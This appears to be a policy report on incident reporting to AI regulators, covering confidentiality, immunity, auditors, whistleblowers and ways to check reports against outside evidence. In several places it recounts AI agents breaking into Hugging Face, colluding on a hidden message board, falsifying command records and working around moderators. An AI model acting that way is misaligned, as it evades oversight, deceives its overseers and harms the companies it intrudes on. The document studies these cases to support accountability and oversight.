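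Critics also have reason to worry about storing many companies' secrets in one place. An exemption from public records law prevents journalists and competitors from obtaining the records, but it doesn't stop hackers, and the Medicare breach showed that an AI agent can get into a government system. Officials can limit the damage by collecting less. A developer could send the state only a summary of its weight security or monitoring systems and keep the details on its own premises for inspectors to read. This would make theft less rewarding, but officials would also have less information to compare.

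The hardest objection to answer is that the reports may achieve little. Goldman expects compliance teams to water down whatever they must disclose, and California's disaster agency said that SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face breach. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief in support of AB 2013, argues that developers control nearly all the information about how their systems work, and that disclosure lets people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. This answers the objection for public reports with real content, but does little to justify a vague summary or a confidential filing that no official has a duty to review. In the AB 2013 case, Bernal left open the possibility that xAI could prove the summaries are of limited use, so a law that produces uninformative reports may also be harder to defend in court.

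## How trust in the authority affects the data

A company that files a report still chooses how much to put in it. That choice depends partly on whether the company trusts the officials who will read the report and anyone they may share it with.

### Three questions a filer asks

Suppose a developer's monitoring failed for nine days, and its agents got into another company's system during a test. Before writing the report, staff are likely to ask whether the authority will keep it secret and use it only as promised, and whether anyone there has the expertise to understand it.

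Companies that doubt the authority can keep their reports secret mostly leave items out. For example, a description of how AI agents got past a monitor would help an attacker, so a company that expects leaks will omit it. Experts consulted for *Beyond Predictable Paths* warned of data leaks and attacks on the reporting infrastructure. Bommasani and colleagues think companies can give a government sensitive commercial information at little risk, but only if the government can assure them that its security is good.

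When a company is unsure how the authority will use its report, it has lawyers review the report first. A statement like "Our monitoring failed for nine days" becomes "an anomaly affected certain evaluation infrastructure", which is true but uninformative. The review also takes time, so the report may arrive late.

A company that doubts the authority's competence will probably send only what the law requires. In California, that is little more than a date and a short description. The company may see no point in sending logs that the authority's staff can't interpret, or fear that an inexperienced official will misread a frank account.

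Officials can't tell from a thin report alone that a company distrusts them, because the company may never have recorded the missing facts. It helps to distinguish the three doubts because they need different remedies. Better computer security, for example, won't reassure a company that fears a lawsuit. Trust probably matters less for plain figures, because a count of training operations leaves less room for careful wording than an explanation of why a safeguard failed.

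### What the laws promise

California exempts employees' warnings and companies' confidential filings from public records requests. Officials must also limit access to reports "related to internal use" to staff with a specific need to know. This restriction probably covers an incident in an internal test, but not one involving only a model already on sale.

The rules on passing reports to others are looser. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the reporting section, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but they do not have to consult the company or get the recipient to promise secrecy. The exemption applies only to California's public records law,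 so a copy sent to the federal government would fall under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has a separate exemption for confidential business information.

New York's office can similarly pass on summaries of internal use. In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but it does not stop the AI Office from using a company's report to enforce the Act against that company. Under the Code of Practice, an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This gives companies some protection, but the AI Office can still investigate whatever the report describes.

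None of these three regimes appears to have a general use limitation. California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026 may make other companies more cautious, because OpenAI itself had disclosed that its models broke into Hugging Face. The suit does not punish disclosure as such, but that may not reassure a company's lawyers.

The Australian government has agreed only to explore a use limitation, and Piper Alderman points out that its announcement of 10 November did not mention one. In October, the parliamentary committee proposed protecting information that companies disclose voluntarily. Its final report extended the proposal to some information that companies must disclose. The extension matters because protecting only voluntary disclosures would cover few incident reports once the law makes them compulsory.

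American statistical law gives much stronger protection. The act that will cover the energy survey of data centres bars officials from using answers for enforcement without the respondent's consent, and an official who wilfully discloses them can be imprisoned for up to five years. A separate law gives census returns similar protection.

*Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau* (Mayer, 2002) adopts a strict definition of confidentiality that a presidential commission on federal statistics proposed in 1971. Under this definition, nobody may disclose data in a way that publicly identifies or harms the respondent, and the data must be immune from legal process. The AI laws include part of the first condition and none of the second. Lawmakers can also withdraw even a strong promise of confidentiality, as Congress did in 1942 when it suspended the confidentiality of census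 returns during the war.

| Rule | Public access | Other officials who may see a report | Use in enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, incident reports | Exempt from the state's public records law | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | The reporting section does not forbid it |
| New York, summaries on internal use | Confidential | Other government bodies, including the Attorney General | Possible |
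| EU AI Act | Confidential under Article 78 | Authorities that apply the Act | Possible; the AI Office receives reports and enforces the rules |
| Australia's plan | Not announced | Not announced | Limits under consideration |
| US statistical law | Totals only | Staff and agents under the same legal duty | Forbidden without the company's consent |

An AI regulator could not adopt the statistical rule unchanged, because the rule would prevent officials from acting against a model they learned was dangerous. The rule works when the government needs only a total, such as how many chips all developers hold.

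### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountaintop. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

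The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, decided to collect reports of near misses. It asked NASA to run the system because NASA was separate from the bodies that investigate and punish. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, with the FAA paying most of the cost. Reporting is voluntary.

Its design addresses all three of the filer's doubts. To keep reports secret, NASA removes identifying details, returns the part of the form with the sender's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original. To limit their use, a federal regulation quoted by NASA (2016) forbids the FAA to use the reports, or information derived from them, "in any enforcement action", except where they concern accidents or crimes. The readers are also competent. Experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics analyse the reports, and may telephone the sender to clarify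 a point. Two analysts screen each report within five working days.

Filing also brings limited immunity. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives the conditions under which the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend a licence, even if it finds a violation from other evidence:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
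- The person filed within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The ten-day rule gives pilots a reason to file quickly, and the "should have known" clause means they gain nothing by failing to look.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA now puts the total at more than 2.3 million. This increase does not measure trust alone, because the number of reports also depends on how much people fly. Air traffic has grown enormously since 1976, and when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, annual reports fell 39 per cent, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020. The secrecy, the immunity and the independent operator were also introduced at about the same time, so the totals can't show which of them matters most. They do show that a confidential system can attract many reports for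 half a century without compelling anyone to file.

This is hard to copy for AI, partly because pilots are on board the aircraft whose faults they report, so they share the public's interest in fixing them. When an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, by contrast, most of the harm falls on that company. Bommasani and colleagues expect reporting to work better when the risk is shared or when reporting comes with a safe harbour. They cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines.

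The second difference is that there are far fewer AI developers than pilots to file reports. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but an anonymous report that hundreds of agents had escaped from a test and attacked a host of AI models would have identified OpenAI at once. Because removing names will often not be enough to hide who filed a report, AI developers would have to rely more on limits on how officials may use it.

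### The European rule on aviation occurrences

In aviation, the EU combines compulsory reporting with protection for those who report. Regulation 376/2014 requires aviation professionals and organisations to report certain safety occurrences, generally within 72 hours, and also allows voluntary reports. Authorities must protect reporters' identities and prevent the reports from being used for purposes other than safety, according to a European Parliament summary. The aim is a "just culture", in which people can admit honest mistakes without punishment. Britain's retained version of the regulation, *Protection of the information source*, withholds this protection for wilful misconduct and for severe, manifest disregard of an obvious risk.

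The European Commission (2021) found that reports entering the central European database rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, more than air traffic growth would predict. But the regulation had also widened the range of reportable events and set common standards, so better protection may explain only part of the increase. A rise in voluntary reports would be stronger evidence of trust, but many national databases do not separate them from compulsory ones.

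The regulation lets aviation authorities agree in advance with prosecutors and courts on how safety reports may be used in legal proceedings. Only seven member states had such an agreement, partly because the agreements were optional and the regulation gave no guidance on their content. Even so, the Commission found that officials seemed to have used the central data only for safety. Companies may therefore have relied more on how officials behaved than on formal guarantees, although the Commission did not test this.

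The evaluation also found a cause of distrust that secrecy cannot fix. At a workshop, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what happened to a report after they sent it, and many were disappointed to receive no feedback. Without a reply, companies have no evidence that anyone has understood their report or even read it. AI regulators could fix this with little effort, because they will receive far fewer reports. A short reply with one informed question would probably do more to build trust than another paragraph of legal assurances.

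### Do promises of confidentiality change answers?

Survey researchers have tested promises of confidentiality by giving some people an assurance and others a weaker one or none. In *Confidentiality assurances and response*, Singer, Von Thurn and Miller (1995) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that stronger assurances did not generally improve response. When the questions were sensitive, assurances produced a small but statistically significant improvement, even after allowing for other differences between the studies.

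Later evidence is mixed. *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires*, a 2023 review of trials, includes one with 25,000 participants in which an assurance of confidentiality multiplied the odds of a reply by 1.33 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.24 to 1.42). This would raise a response rate of 50 per cent to 57 per cent, or one of 20 per cent to 25 per cent. That is a useful gain from adding one sentence, but it comes from a single trial.

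Promises can also discourage people from responding. Mayer describes three experiments in which people were less willing to take part in surveys on harmless subjects after reading an elaborate assurance, apparently because it made them expect difficult or embarrassing questions. In another study, more people returned a census form when the envelope carried a notice that the law required a reply, but a stronger assurance signed by the Census Bureau's director worked no better than the ordinary one. Mayer concludes that assurances don't work on people who don't believe them, and recommends that the bureau keep them short and concentrate on earning trust.

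*It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of privacy in the American census, argues that there is little evidence that guarantees of confidentiality raise response rates. It says people worried less about leaks than about the government asking intrusive questions at all. The choice of questions does affect response rates. *Predicting the Effect of Adding a Citizenship Question to the 2020 Census* cites an experiment in which asking for a Social Security number lowered the mail response rate by 3.4 percentage points.

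These experiments concern households, and they mostly measure whether people reply, not whether they reply truthfully. An AI company has lawyers who will read the statute, so the wording of a covering letter should affect it even less, though a change in the statute could affect it more. The result for sensitive questions is the most relevant, since a company filing an incident report has to describe its own failure. It suggests that protection helps somewhat, but there is no reason to expect a large effect. The Social Security result is a reason not to add sensitive fields that officials do not need. A household that dislikes a question can throw the form away, while a company under a legal duty is more likely to give a vague answer.

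### Sharing cyber-threat data

Since 2015, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act has protected American companies from some lawsuits over sharing technical details of cyberattacks with the government. One channel for sharing them is Automated Indicator Sharing, a free and voluntary service of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It passes on "indicators", such as signs that someone is probing a network, in a form that computers can read.

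Participation has fallen sharply, according to the Homeland Security inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

| Year | Non-federal participants | Federal participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 252 | 52 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 129 | 21 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 117 | 18 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 71 | 17 | 1.1 million |
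| 2024 | 87 | 18 | 10.3 million |

The act was in force throughout these years, so the loss of legal protection cannot explain the decline. The inspector general blames CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep participants. But volume collapsed in 2022 because a federal agency that had shared about nine million indicators stopped over unspecified security concerns, The Record reported. That does involve trust, but a federal agency's loss of confidence is not evidence that companies lost confidence too.

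The recovery in 2024 came largely from one cybersecurity company, which joined in March of that year and supplied more than eight million indicators. Everyone else combined supplied at most 2.3 million. An AI authority that used the number of reports to judge how much its filers trusted it could similarly overestimate that trust if one developer filed many reports defensively.

The inspector general approached 135 participants, but only ten responded. Those ten found the service useful, though participants who had lost faith in it may have been the least likely to answer.

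Industry groups say legal protection is essential. In November 2026, 35 of them pressed Congress to extend it, according to *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap keeps the protection in place until 11 December and that the groups want it to last until 2035. They have an obvious interest in protection from lawsuits, but they may be right that it is essential. Protection has not been enough to keep participants since 2020, but the record can't show how many would have stayed without it.

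CISA's competence is now in doubt too. CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* reports that the agency has lost about a third of its staff, and that organisations which used to ask it for help now turn to industry alliances, consultants and other governments. This evidence concerns requests for help rather than data sharing, but a company that no longer expects useful advice in return has less reason to share data. The staff losses came after the years in the table, so they cannot have caused the earlier fall.

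A company that shares threat data is usually describing an attack by someone else, while an AI developer's incident report often describes harm done by the developer's own product. The developer therefore has more to lose from a leak or lawsuit, and trust in the regulator should matter at least as much to AI developers as it does to companies that share threat data.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

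A company may trust the office that receives its reports but not the rest of the government. Mayer cites a Census Bureau official who suggested that distrust of government in general can spread to a particular agency, even one that has never broken a promise. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a possible test of whether distrust spreads this way among AI companies.

Anthropic sought assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

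The appeals court majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

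A good safety report explains how a developer monitors its model, changes its behaviour and shuts off access in an emergency. These are all ways of influencing a model, so the reasoning about influence might now make a company hesitate to describe them in a document that could reach the Pentagon. California's officials can lawfully send incident reports to the federal government, so a cautious lawyer could advise Anthropic to write less even to a state office it has no dispute with.

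Nobody has shown that distrust of an authority has led a company to report less. Anthropic published the review of its test runs while its dispute with the Pentagon was in the courts, and it has also reported to the European Commission and given METR access to its internal models. None of this suggests that Anthropic has become less open, though its confidential filings could have become less detailed without outsiders knowing. Anthropic also has reasons to stay open that are unrelated to the Pentagon, including its reputation for safety, so other developers may react differently.

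A state could reduce the risk without settling the dispute. Before giving a federal agency a copy of a report, it could require the agency to agree in writing to use the report only for safety, and it could tell the company which agency had asked for it. In an emergency, officials could send the facts immediately and complete the paperwork afterwards.

### When the authority is too close

An authority can also win companies' trust by being too lenient with them. It may then receive fuller reports but act on fewer of them, because officials do not want to damage the relationships they rely on for information.

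Suppose 100 serious incidents occur in a year. A distant authority receives reports of 30 and acts on 60 per cent of them, which is 18. A friendly one receives reports of 80 but acts on only 20 per cent, which is 16. The friendly authority learns of far more incidents and can warn other companies about them, but it corrects slightly fewer. If it published only the number of reports, it would appear much more successful than the distant one.

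The FAA's cooperation with NASA is a good model, but its handling of Southwest Airlines shows that an authority can fail to act even when a company reports a problem. In March 2007 Southwest told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. The responsible FAA official accepted the disclosure and let the aircraft keep flying, and they made 1,451 more flights over the next nine days. The Transportation Department's inspector general later criticised the FAA office for being too collaborative with the airline. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine in 2008, after its own inspectors had raised the alarm.

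Regulators and frontier AI developers could become similarly close, because there are few developers and they employ many of the people with the skills a regulator needs. The European AI Office prefers to start with dialogue and has not yet announced a breach by a model developer. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether it is being sensibly patient in the first months of enforcement or is reluctant to offend companies whose cooperation it needs.

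An authority could help companies judge whether to trust it by publishing what happens to their reports. Each year it could state how many reports it received, how many led to questions, inspections, required changes or fines, and how long each step took, without naming any company. California's yearly account must cover the incidents its disaster agency has reviewed, but the act does not require it to include what anyone did about them. Publishing these figures would also address the European aviation companies' complaint that their reports seemed to disappear.

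### Immunity and accountability

Immunity should encourage companies to report incidents, but it also reduces the penalty for the carelessness that caused them. Kaplow and Shavell's discount for self-reporting preserves the expected penalty, while full immunity gives up that penalty to get information. Full immunity makes most sense where the harm was small, the fault was inadvertent and other companies could learn from the report.

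The FAA's conditions can be applied roughly to the events of 2026. The German wiki episode would be a good candidate for protection because it caused little apparent harm and required no break-in. But some employees had reportedly known about it for weeks, so a ten-day deadline would probably have ruled out immunity unless the company had privately told an authority. The Hugging Face breach fits the conditions poorly because it harmed an outside company and resembled conduct that would be criminal if a person had done it deliberately.

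The "should have known" clause would be especially valuable for AI because a developer that ignored its own monitoring alerts for months could not claim protection by reporting promptly after someone read them. Officials would have to decide how much searching was reasonable, since Anthropic missed one of its four incidents even after a very large review.

Immunity can also be partial. The FAA's version removes a fine or suspension, but the agency can still find a violation. The FAA is barred from using NASA's reports, but it can investigate using other evidence, such as an employee's complaint. An AI law could protect reports in the same way and still let officials order repairs, warn victims and bring a case based on logs they obtained independently. Victims could keep their right to sue, although companies would then remain cautious about what they wrote.

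AI regulators could also separate learning from enforcement, as aviation does. NASA (2017) describes its system as a way to learn and to detect weak signals of danger, not to hold anyone accountable, while accidents must still be reported elsewhere. AI companies would continue to report serious incidents to an authority that could punish them, but would report near misses to a technical body that could not. Developers might try to pass off a serious incident as a near miss, so the law would have to deny protection to any event that companies were required to report to the authority. The technical body would also have to warn the authority about imminent danger, and companies would have to know about that exception before they filed a report.

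## Checking reports against other evidence

A company that trusts the authority may report everything it knows, but officials still have to check whether the report is accurate and find out what the company missed. They can question the company, use auditors, listen to employees and outside researchers, or take physical measurements, such as electricity use.

### Questions from the European Commission

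The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Mondaq's date of 29 August must be too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The safety questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

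On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about specific incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates them to October, citing unnamed people. Virkkunen gave the November date herself, so it is probably right, though there may have been earlier contacts. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

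Asking for a total is a good way to avoid relying on the vague definition of a serious incident. If officials ask for every case in which a model left its test environment, the Commission can fine a company that omits one for giving an incomplete answer. Refusing to answer is also "finable on its own", according to Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web.

But even an honest total may be too low. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. The November questions came 109 days after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents. They went to only two companies, although Punto Informatico reported that Virkkunen had told the Commission's scientific panel in October about incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations too.

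If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test a model itself. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, sets out how companies must provide access and how the Commission appoints independent experts. Testing would show whether a capability report understates what a model can do, but not how many incidents have happened.

Checking reports also requires skilled staff. Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. That is about four for each of the ten or so companies that received safety questions, if those staff did nothing else. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. In an open letter described by Uuk, Pour Demain and others complain that the most demanding duties depend on what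 companies declare about themselves, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' compute use and test results.

The Commission may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources. A spokesperson said on 4 December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

### Auditors and who pays them

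An auditor can look at records that a company would never send to a regulator. According to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, by auditors with expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. The auditors must assess the company's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law.

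But the company hires the auditor, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required many polluting plants to have yearly environmental audits. Each plant chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it.

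The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the usual system. In the other, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

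They also had engineers repeat measurements at plants under the usual system, so that they could compare false reporting in the two groups.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

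The improvement also appeared when the researchers compared reports by the same auditors under both systems, so it did not come simply from having more honest people in one group. But because the experiment introduced most of the changes together, it cannot show how much each contributed. For example, random assignment might achieve little without the repeat measurements.

In Illinois, as in Gujarat's usual system, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, which was the feature that mattered most in Gujarat. Illinois's ban on financial conflicts may exclude auditors who own shares in the company, but the fee is itself a conflict. A state could instead assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a fund that developers pay into. New York already charges large developers a share of its office's costs, so collecting the money should not be difficult.

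Repeating a measurement is harder in AI audits than in pollution checks. An engineer can take a second sample from the same chimney, but "substantial compliance" with a safety framework is a matter of judgement. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that Illinois would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The criticism is fair, and states could partly address it by giving auditors more factual tasks, such as recalculating training compute from the logs, rerunning some of the capability tests, and reading a random sample of the events that the company decided not to report.

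A second auditor could then repeat a fifth of this work. If the first auditor had falsified five results, the second would have a 67 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.8^5). This would need several qualified auditors with no stake in the companies, and there may not yet be enough. It would also be hard to measure whether the change had worked, because there are only a handful of developers.

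New York's planned evaluation centre at Binghamton University could do some of this repeat work, but it is expected to review safety frameworks, which is a more limited task. Reviewers can spot a vague promise or a missing threshold in a framework, but they need logs or access to a model to find out whether the company kept its promises.

If state officials see only a redacted audit report, they cannot judge whether the company removed trade secrets or evidence of a violation. Two National Law Review articles differ on which version the Illinois act requires companies to send. The publication's summary of the act says the state receives a redacted report, while *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says it receives the full one.

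### The outside review of the Hugging Face breach

The review of the Hugging Face breach by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research is the closest thing so far to an audit of an AI incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the review's terms in unusual detail.

| Feature | Terms of the review |
|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July 2026, set by OpenAI |
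| Questions | Seven agreed questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request |
| Time on site | Six days over three visits; the original plan was two days |
| Payment | None, but free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files, supplied by OpenAI |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms |

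In six days, the reviewers found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had used a hidden message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. These were small tests of the technique, but the reviewers could not rule out subtler falsified records.

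The reviewers also checked whether OpenAI had given them enough data. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out gaps, it provided a much larger set. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that their set covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. An auditor could use the same method to check other records that a company supplies.

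This check covered only the agreed period. The reviewers did not examine the use of message boards during training since May, or the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI said it had deactivated the research model behind most of the attack, and the reviewers could not question it.

The volume of data was another obstacle. Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day to cover them all, and most were extremely long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the records. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

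The agreed scope left out OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its plans to fix the problem, which for a reporting authority was the most important omission. The review is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but no evidence of whether OpenAI should have detected the breach earlier or reported it differently. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's account before publication and did not check it.

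Nolan quoted critics of these terms. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said they made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that METR's access depends entirely on OpenAI, so it has reason to stay on good terms with the company. This resembles the problem in Gujarat, except that METR depends on the company for future access rather than a fee.

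METR acknowledges that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to them beyond what they noted. An authority with the power to set the scope of reviews and guarantee access could keep the reviewers' methods while removing much of the pressure on them.

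### Employees who speak up

Employees can tell the authority that their company decided not to report something, even if that decision left no trace in the technical logs. However, they often see only part of what happened. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has launched a tool for whistleblowers, along with channels for complaints and for businesses that build on other companies' models.

Employees may also fear for their jobs. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

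The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public accounts do not show who is right. A company has legitimate reasons to control sensitive information, and an employee could break its rules while trying to help an outside evaluator. Even if OpenAI was justified, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. In the earlier example of 20 employees, if each employee's chance of disclosing a hidden incident fell from 3 to 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of them would disclose it would fall from 46 to 18 per cent.

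California protects whistleblowers who report to certain authorities or to managers, but not those who report to an outside evaluator such as METR. A law could extend the protection to reports made to evaluators that the authority has approved, and set rules for how those evaluators must handle secrets. Employees would then know in advance which conversations were protected.

### Discovery by outsiders

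Outside researchers can study what AI agents leave on public websites without needing permission. The Nightingale collective, the group that found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, worked from the site's records. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, according to Nolan. When moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the other agents on a backup page.

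The researchers also found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to known OpenAI addresses viewed the wiki. They inferred that OpenAI staff had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. The timing supports this, but it does not show who visited or whether they told senior managers. A regulator could use such a finding to ask the company for precise records, such as those showing who opened the page and when.

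This kind of discovery depends partly on luck. The wiki was public and kept a history of its edits, and agents using OpenAI's name posted there. Researchers would find it much harder to trace agents that used a private server or ordinary-looking accounts. Outsiders can also blame the wrong company, because anyone can create an account with "OpenAI" in its name. Outsiders' findings are most useful as leads that officials can check against the company's logs.

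### What can be measured from outside

A physical measurement does not depend on anyone in the company speaking up. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) used one to test what American plants report to the Toxics Release Inventory. Plants must report how much of each listed chemical they release every year, but they may estimate the amounts instead of measuring them.

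The researchers first compared changes in reported air emissions with changes in the concentrations recorded by the Environmental Protection Agency's air monitors. The large reductions that plants reported did not always match the monitor readings. These mismatches alone do not prove that the plants lied, because a monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and other sources, wind can carry emissions away from it, and a plant may have changed its estimation method.

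Their second test looked at the first digits of the figures. In many collections of numbers that range from very small to very large, low first digits are more common than high ones. Under this pattern, called Benford's law, the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is:

P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30.1 per cent of the numbers should start with 1 and 4.6 per cent with 9. People who invent figures tend to spread the first digits too evenly. De Marchi and Hamilton found that reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, departed from the expected pattern, while monitor readings for the same chemicals followed it more closely. The discrepancy is a reason to suspect the reports, though rounding and crude estimates can also distort first digits.

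The first-digit test will rarely work for frontier developers, because they report so few numbers. With 20 honest figures, the share starting with 1 would have a standard error of about ten percentage points, so the test would catch only very crudely invented figures. With 1,000 figures, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points. The test would be better suited to the European energy database, which covers hundreds of data centres with 24 indicators for each, provided it used only indicators that vary widely in size.

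Checking reports against monitors applies better to AI. Suppose a developer reports the training run from the earlier example, which would have used about 56 gigawatt-hours over 84 days. If the site's meter recorded 170 gigawatt-hours in that time, officials could ask what used the other 114. It might have been an unreported training run, or customers using older models. Officials can therefore use power data to identify claims that are physically impossible or capacity that is unexplained.

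Satellite images help find sites that nobody has registered. The research group Epoch AI uses them with building permits to estimate the power capacity of large data centres, partly from the cooling equipment visible outside. Images show construction over months, but not which company rents the chips. They are less useful for small clusters inside ordinary buildings.

Thermal images can show whether equipment is running. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, published thermal images of xAI's data centre in Memphis. They appeared to show 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although the city's mayor had said that only 15 were in use. The dispute was about air pollution, but on-site turbines also supply electricity that doesn't appear in a grid operator's records.

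Officials can also compare companies' reports with chip sales. If manufacturers sold a million advanced chips in a country and registered owners declared 700,000, the other 300,000 would be unaccounted for. Some might be in small clusters, in storage or already resold abroad. Estimates of smuggling show how uncertain this accounting can be. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

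### Verification built into hardware

Chips could in principle keep records of their own work that the owner cannot easily alter. The best-known proposal is Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model. It has three parts:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of its training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors take a sample of chips and check that the record would produce the fingerprints found on them.
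3. Authorities track chip sales, so that a developer cannot avoid the system by using chips that inspectors do not know about.

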